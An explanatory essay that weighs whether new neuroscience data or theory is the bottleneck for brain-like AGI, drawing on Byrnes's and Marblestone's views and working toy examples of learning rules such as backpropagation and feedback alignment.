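# Is neuroscience discovery the bottleneck for building brain-like AGI?

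## The question and the background needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that could do everything human intelligence does, including founding a company and running it for years without help. Brain-like AGI is AGI whose main learning and reasoning algorithms resemble the brain's. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about what stands in the way, particularly about whether engineers must wait for new discoveries in neuroscience.

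A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, called future advances in such mapping "only slightly helpful" for understanding how the cortex learns. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind who now heads the science organisation Convergent Research, puts far more weight on new measurements. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* how the brain gets so much ability out of so little data, Marblestone said he didn't know. He doubted that a lot of smart people thinking about it would necessarily find the answer, and he wanted to give neuroscience much more powerful tools.

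Marblestone and Byrnes agree on much. Marblestone has adopted much of Byrnes's theory of the brain, and Byrnes thanks him for comments on the connectomics post. Byrnes also wants people to fund brain maps, mainly because he expects them to be very useful for understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both have a stake in the answer. Byrnes hopes that understanding of the cortex comes late, to leave more time for safety research, so a map that helps little with the cortex is good news to him. Convergent Research backs E11 Bio, a project to make brain mapping cheaper. They disagree about how far a wiring map would narrow down the cortex's learning algorithm.

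### Copying an algorithm and simulating a brain

A system counts as brain-like only if its algorithms resemble the brain's. Engineers may have copied them from neuroscience or discovered them independently, and the hardware can be ordinary chips.

Whole brain emulation, by contrast, means simulating one particular brain in enough detail to preserve its memories and behaviour. This would require that brain's connectome and, as Byrnes points out, much that a connectome leaves out: glia (non-neuronal cells), any information that neurons store in gene expression, and neuropeptides (signalling molecules) and their receptors. Somebody building brain-like AGI can skip anything that matters only for preserving one person's memories, because the system will acquire its own. Byrnes therefore expects that people working towards emulation would come to understand the brain's learning algorithms on the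 way, and that someone would use those algorithms to build AGI before the emulation was ready.

### The parts of the brain

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical and chemical signals to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal reaches the next. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, according to Axios' *Looking to AI to understand how we learn* (2019), and the usual assumption is that learning consists mainly of strengthening some and weakening others. Five larger structures come up again and again:

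- The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, involved in vision, hearing, language, planning and deliberate movement.
- The striatum lies beneath the cortex, takes input from it, and helps to select actions and to learn from reward.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating and timing movements; it contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet people can live independently and hold down a job without one.
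- The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain with circuits for hunger, body temperature, aggression and parenting.
- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing and many reflexes.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he revised in January 2026, Byrnes sorts these structures by whether they learn from scratch. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, about 90% of the brain by volume, start out producing signals that don't help the animal and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He calls this group the Learning Subsystem. He calls the hypothalamus and brainstem the Steering Subsystem, which he thinks is largely innate and works from birth. For instance, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

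The Steering Subsystem also supplies innate drives, which are genetically specified sources of reward or aversion, such as hunger, curiosity or a social instinct. In a deliberately simplified example from Byrnes's next post, *Two subsystems*, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status. The same split means that brain-like AGI need not have human motives, since programmers could pair a cortex-like algorithm with any reward they liked, including a bank balance.

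This picture of the brain is a hypothesis. Marblestone, who recommends it in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, says its details are far from validated. Byrnes says the psychologist Steven Pinker and others would probably reject it because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Opinions also differ on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm with different inputs and settings. If it is true, a researcher who understood one patch of cortex would already understand much about the rest. Byrnes believes in cortical uniformity, though he grants that the settings and the wiring between areas could be fairly complicated.

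### The learning algorithm and the trained model

Most of the argument about brain maps turns on a distinction that one tiny neural network is enough to show. The network has one input, one connection and one output. Its output is the input multiplied by the strength of the connection, known as its weight, which starts at 0. The task is to answer 6 when the input is 2. After each attempt, this rule adjusts the weight:

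change in weight = 0.1 × (correct answer − output) × input

On the first attempt the output is 0, so the error is 6 and the weight rises by 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2. On the second the output is 2.4, the error is 3.6, and the weight rises by 0.72 to 1.92. The steps keep shrinking and the weight settles at 3.

The final weight of 3, together with the behaviour it produces, is the trained model. The learning algorithm that produced it consists of the formula, the setting of 0.1, the starting weight and the layout of the network. The formula alone is the learning rule, which determines how much each connection changes and in response to which signals. If the correct answer had been 10, the same learning algorithm would have produced a weight of 5. So an engineer who wants a network that can learn new tasks needs the learning algorithm rather than a copy of the final weight.

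A cruder rule, which adds 0.1 whenever the answer is too low and subtracts 0.1 whenever it is too high, would also have ended at a weight of 3, after thirty attempts. Somebody who measured the finished network's weight could not tell which of the two rules had trained it. Byrnes has the same complaint about connectomes of the cortex, which he says mainly record the parameters of a trained model and bear only indirectly on how learning produced them. Marblestone accepts the distinction. He told Patel that he wants to describe the brain by its architecture, learning rules and starting conditions, and doesn't need to know how it represents the Golden Gate Bridge. But a connectome has far more structure than a single weight, and he thinks it would add a huge number of constraints on which algorithms could be at work.

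The toy network also leaves out the hardest part of learning. It has only one connection, so any error must come from that connection, but a large network has billions of connections in many layers, and the learning procedure has to work out which of them contributed to an error or a success. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The standard solution in machine learning is backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change to each weight would change the error. Quanta Magazine (2021) counted it among the reasons that deep networks dominate AI. Researchers still dispute whether the brain does anything equivalent. Randall O'Reilly (2026) offers an answer in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, and there are many rival proposals.

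### Three jobs

Byrnes divides the building of brain-like AGI into three jobs:

1. Reverse-engineer the learning parts of the brain (cortex, striatum and cerebellum) well enough for AGI.
2. Reverse-engineer everything else, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, well enough for AGI.
3. Build the thing, which means writing fast code for suitable hardware, debugging it and running the training.

Understanding the brain "well enough for AGI" requires much less work than understanding it completely. A complete account of the hypothalamus would have to cover goosebumps, vomiting and salt appetite, and an AGI needs none of them. Byrnes guesses that the indispensable drives are something like curiosity, perhaps with a drive to attend to human speech and activity. Today's software can already detect speech, so he thinks a competent researcher might get a sufficient set of drives working after a couple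 of tries, or might find it very hard. He considers giving an AGI drives that make it kind a much larger problem. He expects the engineering to add only a couple of years. For the learning parts, five years, twenty and a hundred all seem possible to him.

If he is roughly right about the engineering, most of the uncertainty about timing comes from how long the reverse-engineering will take. But if getting a correct algorithm running would still take decades, faster neuroscience would help much less than it seems to.

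### What makes a step the bottleneck

Neuroscience discovery is the bottleneck for building brain-like AGI if speeding it up would make that AGI arrive sooner, while speeding up the other steps would not. A step can be slow, expensive and necessary without being the bottleneck.

As an invented example, suppose that collecting new brain data takes 15 years and working out the theory takes 10. The data step might be mapping an entire mammalian brain, whose wiring is too fine for traditional light microscopes to resolve (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). The theory step ends when somebody can write down a working algorithm. Engineering comes afterwards and adds the same number of years in every case, so the table omits it.

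| How the steps relate (all figures invented) | Years to finish | If data collection takes half as long | If theory takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory starts only when the data are complete | 25 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Both run in parallel, and the result needs both | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Existing data are enough, so only theory remains | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When data collection and theory run one after the other, speeding up either one helps, so neither is rate-limiting in the strict sense, though data collection takes longer and so leaves more time to save. When they run in parallel, data collection is rate-limiting, because theorists who finish in 5 years instead of 10 still have to wait for the data. Cutting data collection from 15 years to 7.5 would then bring the finish forward by only 5 years, because theory would still take 10 and become the bottleneck. If existing data are enough, a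 faster microscope doesn't bring the finish forward.

The answer therefore depends on how long each step takes and, to a large extent, on whether theorists can make progress before the new data arrive. The work may well be partly sequential and partly parallel, with theorists making some progress from old papers and then stalling until they get a particular measurement.

The value of faster data collection also depends on whether another route gets there first. Suppose machine-learning researchers, using no neuroscience, would reach an equivalent algorithm in 12 years (also an invented figure). If theory has to wait for data, the neuroscience route takes 25 years, or 17.5 with faster data collection. The machine-learning researchers finish first either way, so faster data collection does not bring the algorithm any sooner. If data and theory run in parallel, halving the data step lets the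 neuroscience route finish first, in 10 years instead of the machine-learning researchers' 12. Marblestone reasons similarly about his own field. He conceded to Patel that having a connectome will probably not matter much if AI transforms the world within a few years, but that it could on a timescale of ten years or so.

### Three positions

On the theory-first view, the existing literature contains enough to work out the brain's learning algorithm, but researchers still need to interpret it. Byrnes leans toward this view about the cortex, and estimates that researchers have already published hundreds of thousands of papers on its structure.

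On the data-first view, nobody can identify the algorithm until neuroscientists make new measurements, because too many candidates fit the existing data. Marblestone is close to this position and thinks a focused mapping effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars could make real progress.

The third position is that machine learning researchers will find algorithms equivalent to the brain's, or good enough to replace them, without help from neuroscience. Its supporters cite the "bitter lesson", as the computer scientist Rich Sutton called it in 2019. Asterisk summarises this as the finding that simple, general methods with massive computing power and data outperformed hand-crafted designs, including brain-inspired ones.

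## The argument that existing literature is enough

Byrnes's theory-first case, made across several posts, rests on five claims. A learning algorithm is far simpler than the trained model it produces. People can understand what useful function a brain circuit performs without knowing how its cells perform it. The cortex runs roughly one algorithm everywhere. Engineers can copy the cortex's large-scale architecture from published anatomy. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal learned.

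### A simple procedure with a complicated result

Byrnes supports the claim about simplicity with an analogy to artificial neural networks. OpenAI once published pictures of what individual units in trained image networks respond to, and the responses vary enormously. Programmers wrote only a comparatively short training procedure, and the variety emerged as it ran. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that the cortex's complexity arises in the same way, so a researcher looking for the learning procedure can ignore most of the complexity in an adult brain.

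Byrnes also points out that human brains invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with. He can see how an algorithm might do this if it were built on very general regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often composed of other things, but not how a huge pile of special-purpose tricks would.

This is a good argument against picturing the cortex as thousands of unrelated mechanisms, but a weaker one about how soon anyone will find the algorithm, because even a short formula can be hard to find. "Patterns tend to recur" is a hint about the design, but many different procedures would exploit it.

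### What a circuit does and how it does it

Neuroscientists often say that understanding the brain will take centuries, and Byrnes agrees in a sense. In his early post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he distinguishes a circuit's useful function from its biological implementation, and argues that the function can be easy to understand even when the implementation is hopeless to understand.

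Byrnes's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have clearly established its connectome and spent decades studying the circuit with electrodes, cell biology and computer models. According to passages he quotes from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, they still cannot fully explain how even some small portions of it work. The same neuron can behave very differently in two individuals, and a cell can change its composition over time. (Byrnes says he hasn't checked the book's references.) But the circuit's output is a rhythm, which an engineer can produce with one line of code.

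Byrnes thinks this generalises. If a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and write ordinary software that does the same. He is most confident of this for the cortex, which he describes as building a predictive model and using it to choose actions that bring reward. Any trick the cortex uses must help with prediction or action, so people should be able to understand why it helps. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know which abilities they want to explain in human intelligence, whereas any quirk of a worm neuron might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

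One weakness of the lobster analogy is that the cortex's function is specified in much less detail. "Produce a steady rhythm" is close to a complete specification that a programmer could start from now, but "build a predictive model and act on it" leaves nearly everything open, including how to learn from few examples, which Marblestone said he couldn't explain. Byrnes himself describes the cortex as using some techniques we understand and others we don't. The lobster example shows that engineers can skip the cell biology once they know the function in enough detail, but it gives no reason to think that anyone knows the cortex's function that well yet.

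### What the size of the genome rules out

A simple calculation often comes up in support of the idea that the cortex learns nearly everything. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. Suppose that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs only 1 bit, enough to say "strong" or "weak":

- genome: 3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes
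- synapses: 100 trillion × 1 bit = 100 trillion bits, or about 12.5 terabytes

Specifying the synapses at one bit each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. This understates the gap, because identifying which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, and much of the genome is used for other things, such as building the liver.

So genes cannot set the strength of each synapse separately. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell sees this as evidence for general-purpose learning over inborn mental modules, though he admits it is hard to quantify. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. Even if the entire genome were used only to wire them, it would supply about an eighth of a bit per cell. He thinks chance determines the fine details of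 their wiring, and notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar set of cells.

But the calculation only limits wiring detail that follows no pattern. A short instruction such as "connect each neuron to its nearest neighbours" would specify trillions of connections. Evolution could therefore have built in a great deal of orderly structure using little genetic information.

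The calculation also doesn't show that the learning algorithm is simple. At fifty characters a line, 775 megabytes of computer code would be about 15 million lines. If only 1% of the genome described how the cortex learns, that would still allow 155,000 lines, which is a big program. Byrnes remarks that the cortex could in principle contain 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still learn everything from scratch. He doesn't believe it contains that many, but the whole genome, divided equally among them, would allow about 300 lines for each.

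### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

If the cortex repeats one basic circuit across its whole surface, an idea called cortical uniformity, there is much less work to do, and some evidence supports it. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the idea in 1978 because the cortex's layers and cell types look so similar from place to place.

Byrnes also notes that older parts of the cortex have three layers and most of the rest has six, but anatomists find fairly continuous gradations between the two. He argues that these intermediate forms should work if the two types run a single algorithm with different settings, but not if they run unrelated algorithms, just as no useful program lies halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles.

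In the best-known experiment, reported in 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This auditory cortex developed cells tuned to edges at particular angles, which are typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Cannell also cites a 2011 study in which Thaler and colleagues scanned blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and found that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

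In 2014 Marblestone was on the sceptical side of this argument. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) pointed out that nearly four decades of research had produced no consensus on whether a universal cortical circuit exists. The computer scientist Tom Dean had already examined the single-algorithm idea with his Google colleagues Corrado and Shlens in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012).

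In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean objected that the ferret rerouting had worked only between areas that receive input from the senses, which might well share a pattern-recognition design. The rewired cortex also kept some of its original properties, and its anatomy changed only partly. They knew of no published case in the following decade in which anyone had sent visual input to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. Cannell replies that crude surgery might explain the ferrets' poor eyesight. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about the prefrontal cortex. The echolocators don't answer it either, since they too reused a sensory area. The rerouting experiments are decent evidence that sensory areas are partly interchangeable, but they leave open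 whether the areas behind planning and reasoning learn in the same way.

Marcus and colleagues also collected measured differences between areas:

| Feature | Sensory areas | Frontal and motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type of inhibitory neuron | Cells containing the protein parvalbumin, about 75% in primary visual cortex | Cells containing the protein calretinin, about 45% in prefrontal cortex |
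| Spines (small bumps that receive synapses) on each pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type | Fewest in primary visual areas | Up to 23 times as many in prefrontal cortex |
| Prominent local pathways | Upwards, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2 | Downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5, in motor cortex |
| Excitatory synapses under repeated use | Usually weaken for a short time, as in most of the cortex | Some in frontal cortex strengthen for a short time |

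Byrnes accepts that such differences are real and important, but he regards them as different settings and wiring for a single algorithm, much as two artificial networks can share a training procedure and differ in size and layout. This is easy to believe for the number of spines or the mix of cell types, but less obvious for local pathways that run in opposite directions. If long-term synaptic change followed different rules in different areas, a researcher who understood visual cortex would still have to work out the rules used elsewhere.

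Marcus and his co-authors hypothesized that most of the cortex shares the same cell shapes and layers, while molecular labels on the cells determine the last details. Neurons with one label might connect preferentially to neurons with a matching molecule, while others that look identical under the microscope might adjust their connections according to experience. They hadn't shown that this happens. But if it does, the cortex would look uniform to anyone who lacked detailed data on local connections. That would weaken the case for the theory-first view, because the older anatomy that suggested uniformity would look much the same whether or not the cortex is uniform.

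Their other challenge was a list of ten computations for which they thought the cortex might need separate building blocks. The list includes recognising objects quickly, holding something in working memory, putting events in order, and variable binding, which means attaching an item to a role, such as "dog" to "subject of the sentence". They called the list a preliminary guess.

Byrnes once tried to derive all ten from one common algorithm, in which the cortex builds small predictive models and combines them. To understand "You jump", for example, it would combine a model of "you", a model of "jump" and a model of a noun followed by a verb. Working memory might just be models that fade slowly after use. He admitted that he hadn't looked into several of the ten properly, and he later added a warning that the piece contained mistakes and confusions from early in his study of neuroscience.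 The piece is only a sketch of how one algorithm might account for the list.

He gives a better reply in his later work, where he argues that one learning algorithm can produce many different trained models. Engineers have trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to generate text, images, music and commands for robots. A list of the different things an adult cortex computes is therefore weak evidence that it uses different learning algorithms. This reply works well for abilities that a network could plausibly pick up through training, but less well for machinery that might have to exist before learning can start, such as variable binding.

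The argument depends less on uniformity than it might seem. Byrnes says he would still consider the problem tractable if uniformity were false. Marblestone took a similar position a year or two after the 2014 essay. In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation*, he said it was an open question whether the brain uses a small number of algorithms. He would count even 20 or 30 as small, since researchers might hope to understand all of them and how they interact, though a theorist who had worked out one of 30 would still have most of them left to understand.

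### The objection from innate structure

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, has raised a different objection, notably in a 2019 paper on what artificial networks could learn from animal brains. He stresses how much animals can do without learning. In an article from the laboratory, he says that their DNA encodes the instructions for many behaviours, and that even human language depends on neural circuits that are "primed and ready" to learn it. If so, an engineer who copied only the cortex's learning algorithm would leave out something that evolution had already built in.

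Byrnes replies that Zador treats the whole brain as one thing and overlooks the Steering Subsystem, where Byrnes locates innate behaviours. He adds that innate knowledge can shape what the cortex learns without being stored there. He imagines a bird born knowing how to judge a song but not how to sing one. A learning algorithm could find a good song by trial and error, and the behaviour would look innate because every bird of the species would end up singing the same song. In a later essay for Asterisk, Marblestone presents cortical uniformity far more sympathetically than he did in 2014, and cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

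That answers the point about instinct fairly well, but language is harder to explain. The cortex might be ready for language because the right areas are connected and an innate drive makes babies attend to speech, which would fit Byrnes's view. Or evolution might have given the cortex something more like a partly trained network. The genome calculation doesn't show which is right, since 775 megabytes is ample space to encode a partly trained network. Byrnes rejects this second explanation, mainly because his own account has worked well when he has used it to explain other facts.

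### Copying the architecture

Byrnes admits that the cortex's architecture could be complicated, citing a 2016 study in which Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas. But he argues that engineers don't have to reinvent this layout, because they can "crib the answers" from the neuroscience literature. He also expects that they could leave much of it out, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

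The small amount of information involved supports his argument. There are 32,220 possible one-way connections among 180 areas, so a table of which area sends signals to which would fit in a spreadsheet. Much of the evidence for such a table comes from tracer studies, in which researchers inject a substance that travels along nerve fibres and see where it ends up. Byrnes has searched through probably hundreds of tracer papers, and says he would happily give up twenty brain-scanning papers for one of them.

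But the spreadsheet would leave out parts of the innate design he describes. He thinks that different areas may learn at different speeds, that these speeds change as a child develops, and that chemical signals such as acetylcholine adjust them from moment to moment. In *My computational framework for the brain* he adds that different parts of the cortex learn to predict different signals, and that some get their own dopamine training signals while others get none. Tracer studies can show where a fibre runs, but not whether it carries an error, a reward or ordinary information. An engineer could try to find the missing settings by experiment, as machine learning researchers routinely do, but nobody knows how long that would take for a system of this kind.

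### What a map of the cortex records

The last claim is that a connectome of the cortex mostly records trained parameters, which don't reveal the rule that produced them, just as the toy network's final weight didn't. Byrnes also doubts that many more maps would change much, because researchers already have an enormous literature on cortical structure and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

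His post on legible functions contains an example from outside the cortex. Two models of how simple visual circuits detect motion had competed for over half a century when, in 2017, researchers published the connectome of a motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly, including which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it. According to *The Idea of the Brain*, this didn't settle which model was right. The example is awkward for both sides of the bottleneck debate, because fifty years of theorising hadn't settled the question either.

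Even if a large map consists mostly of trained parameters, it also records architecture, such as which types of cell connect to which, in which layers and in what proportions. This architecture should be similar in two mice that have had quite different lives, so researchers could separate it from what the animals learned by looking for what stays the same across animals. With enough molecular detail, maps of several areas could also test the idea that the cortex only looks uniform. Byrnes is right that a map doesn't directly reveal a learning rule, but researchers could still use one to learn about the rest of the learning algorithm.

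### Four requirements, and which is scarce

Byrnes says that understanding a part of the brain well enough to simulate it takes four things:

1. Observations that narrow down the possibilities, such as wiring maps, recordings and studies of brain damage.
2. An idea of what that part of the brain is for.
3. An algorithm that could plausibly serve that purpose.
4. Enough person-hours to fit the other three together.

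Byrnes's account of granule cells is an example of this working well. Neuroscientists have known for decades that these neurons are tiny and extremely numerous, and that they sit near the inputs of the cerebellum and several other structures. He believes their purpose is to make learning easier for the cells that come next. In his account, they mix the incoming signals at random in a huge number of combinations, some of which turn out to be useful by luck. The next cells then only have to learn which mixtures to use, so the brain doesn't have to pass error signals back through several layers, which is difficult for real neurons. Byrnes didn't need a new brain map to develop this account, although he says he can't be sure that the mixing is random.

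He doesn't explicitly rank the four requirements, but he evidently doesn't think observations are the scarce one for the cortex, or he would expect more from new maps. Researchers aren't obviously scarce either, since he complains that nearly all those with a talent for algorithms already work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. That leaves good ideas about purpose and algorithm, and the work of checking them against the published literature. He says that few neuroscientists ask the questions he considers central, such as what signal a given area learns from and where that signal comes from.

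### Why outsiders can't fully check

Even if every step of this argument holds, it doesn't establish when the work will be finished, and Byrnes allows anywhere from five to a hundred years for the learning parts of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, he makes himself estimate the time to superintelligent brain-like AGI and says 5 to 25 years, but immediately adds that it might be more or less. In his early post, he described the belief that we already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledged that many people who know far more than he does disagree. He mainly argues against the confident claim that success within twenty years is impossible. His case against that claim is good, but it falls far short of showing that the existing papers are sufficient.

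The other difficulty is that he deliberately leaves out the details of how the learning algorithms work, because he thinks they would do a lot to make AI more powerful and very little to make it safe. This is reasonable if he is right about the danger, but it means readers can't tell how much of the cortex's algorithm he has actually reconstructed. They can examine only the broad framework and his report that it keeps producing satisfying explanations. He argues that assumptions as restrictive as his would soon have led to a dead end if they were false. That may be true, but he is the one judging whether the explanations are satisfying.

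The natural independent test of a candidate algorithm would be to train it on realistic sights and sounds and see whether it develops the features that neuroscientists find in the cortex. Cannell reports that a wide variety of learning algorithms pass this test, and he takes that as proof that one general algorithm could underlie the whole cortex. But because so many algorithms pass, passing does little to show which one the cortex uses.

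## The argument that rival learning rules cannot be told apart without new data

The data-first view starts from the claim that too many learning rules fit what neuroscientists know about the cortex. Marblestone told Patel that, besides the learning rule, nobody knows the cortex's training objective (the quantity that learning improves, such as prediction accuracy) or even how its areas connect to one another. He called these questions "all commingled" because a guess about one depends on guesses about the others.

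Two different learning rules can explain the same measurement. Suppose a researcher measures a single synapse while an animal learns. The input is 2, the receiving neuron's output is 4, and the synapse's weight then rises by 0.8. A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. If it changes the weight by 0.1 × output × input, it gives 0.8. The error-correcting rule from the toy network, 0.1 × (correct answer − output) × input, also gives 0.8 if the correct answer was 8.

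So the researcher measures again. This time the input is 3, the output is 6 and the weight rises by 1.8. The Hebbian rule predicts that rise, but so does the error-correcting rule if the correct answer was now 12. Anyone who doesn't know what the neuron is learning to do can always pick a correct answer that makes the error-correcting rule fit. If the researcher had known that the correct answer was 8 both times, that rule would have predicted a rise of only 0.6, and the second measurement would have refuted it.

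Programmers can avoid this problem by holding the architecture fixed. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares networks trained by different rules with the visual cortex, and uses the same layers for every rule so that any difference must come from the rule. Neuroscientists can't hold the brain's architecture fixed, and they don't fully know what it is.

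### How backpropagation assigns credit

Backpropagation is the standard against which researchers compare the other candidates. Two layers of weights are enough to show how it works. Take a network with one input, two neurons in a middle ("hidden") layer and one output. The weights a₁ and a₂ connect the input to the hidden neurons, and the weights b₁ and b₂ connect the hidden neurons to the output. For an input x:

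- hidden activity: h₁ = a₁x and h₂ = a₂x
- output: y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂
- error: e = correct answer − y

The second-layer weights are easy to train, because the error appears right where they end. The toy network's rule still works, with r as the learning rate:

change in b₁ = r × e × h₁

For the first layer, the procedure has to work out how much a₁ contributed to the error. Raising a₁ slightly raises h₁ by x times as much, and this in turn changes the output by b₁ times as much again. So the rule is:

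change in a₁ = r × (b₁ × e) × x

The part in brackets is hidden neuron 1's share of the error. For a network of any width, engineers write the same rule as ΔW₀ = r Wᵀe xᵀ. Here W₀ is the table of first-layer weights, W is the table of second-layer weights, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by Wᵀ carries the errors from the outputs back to the hidden neurons.

The formula for a₁ contains b₁, which a computer program can read from memory. In a brain, b₁ would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's output fibre, and the neuron has no obvious access to it. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) reports that signals travelling backwards along the fibre are orders of magnitude too slow. A separate feedback pathway could carry the error, but its synapses would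 have to copy the forward ones exactly and keep up as they changed. The cortex has many feedback connections, but neuroscientists don't believe they match so precisely. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem.

Another objection is that real neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, which lack the smooth slopes that backpropagation's calculus requires, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) note in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how neural networks compute and learn. The backward pass also can't start until the forward pass has finished, and the network must store all its activity in the meantime. For a sequence such as speech, the usual method stores the whole history and works back through it.

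### Feedback that doesn't match

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and his co-authors introduced in 2016, avoids weight transport by sending the error back through fixed random weights instead of a copy of the forward weights. The first-layer rule becomes ΔW₀ = r Be xᵀ, where B is the table of random weights. The second layer learns as before.

The table below shows one update under each method. The input is 2, the correct answer is 6 and the learning rate is 0.01. Both first-layer weights start at 0.5, so both hidden neurons have an activity of 1. The second-layer weights start at 2 and −1, which makes the output 1 and the error 5. Feedback alignment uses random feedback weights of 1 and 0.5.

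| | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to hidden neuron 1 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Signal to hidden neuron 2 | −1 × 5 = −5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| New a₁ | 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.6 |
| New a₂ | 0.5 − 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.01 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.55 |
| New b₁ and b₂ | 2.05 and −0.95 | 2.05 and −0.95 |
| New output | 2.11 | 1.415 |
| New error | 3.89 | 4.585 |

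Hidden neuron 2 lowers the output, so its activity a₂ should fall, but feedback alignment raises it because the random feedback weight has the wrong sign. The error still shrinks because the correct change to a₁ outweighs this mistake. With learning in the second layer alone, the output would have reached just 1.10.

Random feedback helps as long as, on average, it pushes the hidden layer within 90 degrees of the direction given by backpropagation. For a single output, this means the products of the forward weights and their matching feedback weights must add up to more than zero. Here the sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5, and the angle is 53 degrees. With feedback weights of −1 and 1, the sum would have been −3, and the updates to the first layer would at first have increased the error.

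The method works because the forward weights gradually come to resemble the feedback weights. In the example, hidden neuron 1 has the larger feedback weight, so its activity grows faster, which makes b₁ grow faster than b₂ on the next update. The first update reduces the angle from 53 to 51 degrees. In the experiments of Lillicrap and colleagues, the angle began near 90 degrees and soon fell, but never reached zero. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, backpropagation got 2.4% wrong and feedback alignment got 2.1% wrong. Its error rate was still only 2.4% after the researchers randomly removed half the forward and half the feedback connections.

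This result makes the brain's learning rule harder to identify. The lack of precisely matching feedback had seemed to rule out anything like backpropagation in the cortex, but it rules out only exact backpropagation.

### Local errors and local targets

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) suggested a more general way around the problem. Feedback might change neurons' activity, and the difference between their activity with and without feedback could then serve as the error signal. A synapse would need only local information. Several proposals use local differences of some kind.

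In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and dedicated error neurons signal the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. Learning then goes as follows:

1. The input and the correct output are both held fixed, which creates errors somewhere in between.
2. The hidden neurons adjust their activity over many small steps until the errors are as small as they can make them.
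3. Each synapse changes in proportion to the activity at one end and the remaining error at the other.

Settling in the second step spreads the error through the network. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a proof by Whittington and Bogacz that the resulting changes match those of backpropagation under certain conditions. This takes extra time because the network has to settle for every example.

Target propagation gives each layer a target instead of an error. If the last layer doubles whatever it receives and the output should be 6, the layer before it should have produced 3. If it produced 2, it adjusts its incoming weights to get closer to 3. A second set of connections, trained on the network's own activity, calculates these targets by running each layer in reverse. Training is often unstable, according to *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025), and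 researchers keep producing variants to fix this. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, cites at least seven papers on target propagation and its relatives.

### Bursts and rewards

Burst-dependent plasticity is based on the anatomy of pyramidal cells, which have one set of dendrites (the branches that receive signals) near the cell body and another near the surface of the cortex, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. These cells fire either single spikes or rapid bursts. In the model that Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, the forward signal determines the combined rate of single spikes and bursts, while feedback to the upper dendrites determines what fraction of them are bursts. Recently active synapses onto the cell strengthen when this fraction is higher than usual and weaken when it is lower.

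One cell can therefore carry both an activity and an error, without a separate population of neurons to send errors backwards. But *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) says biologists have not firmly established that bursts carry error information.

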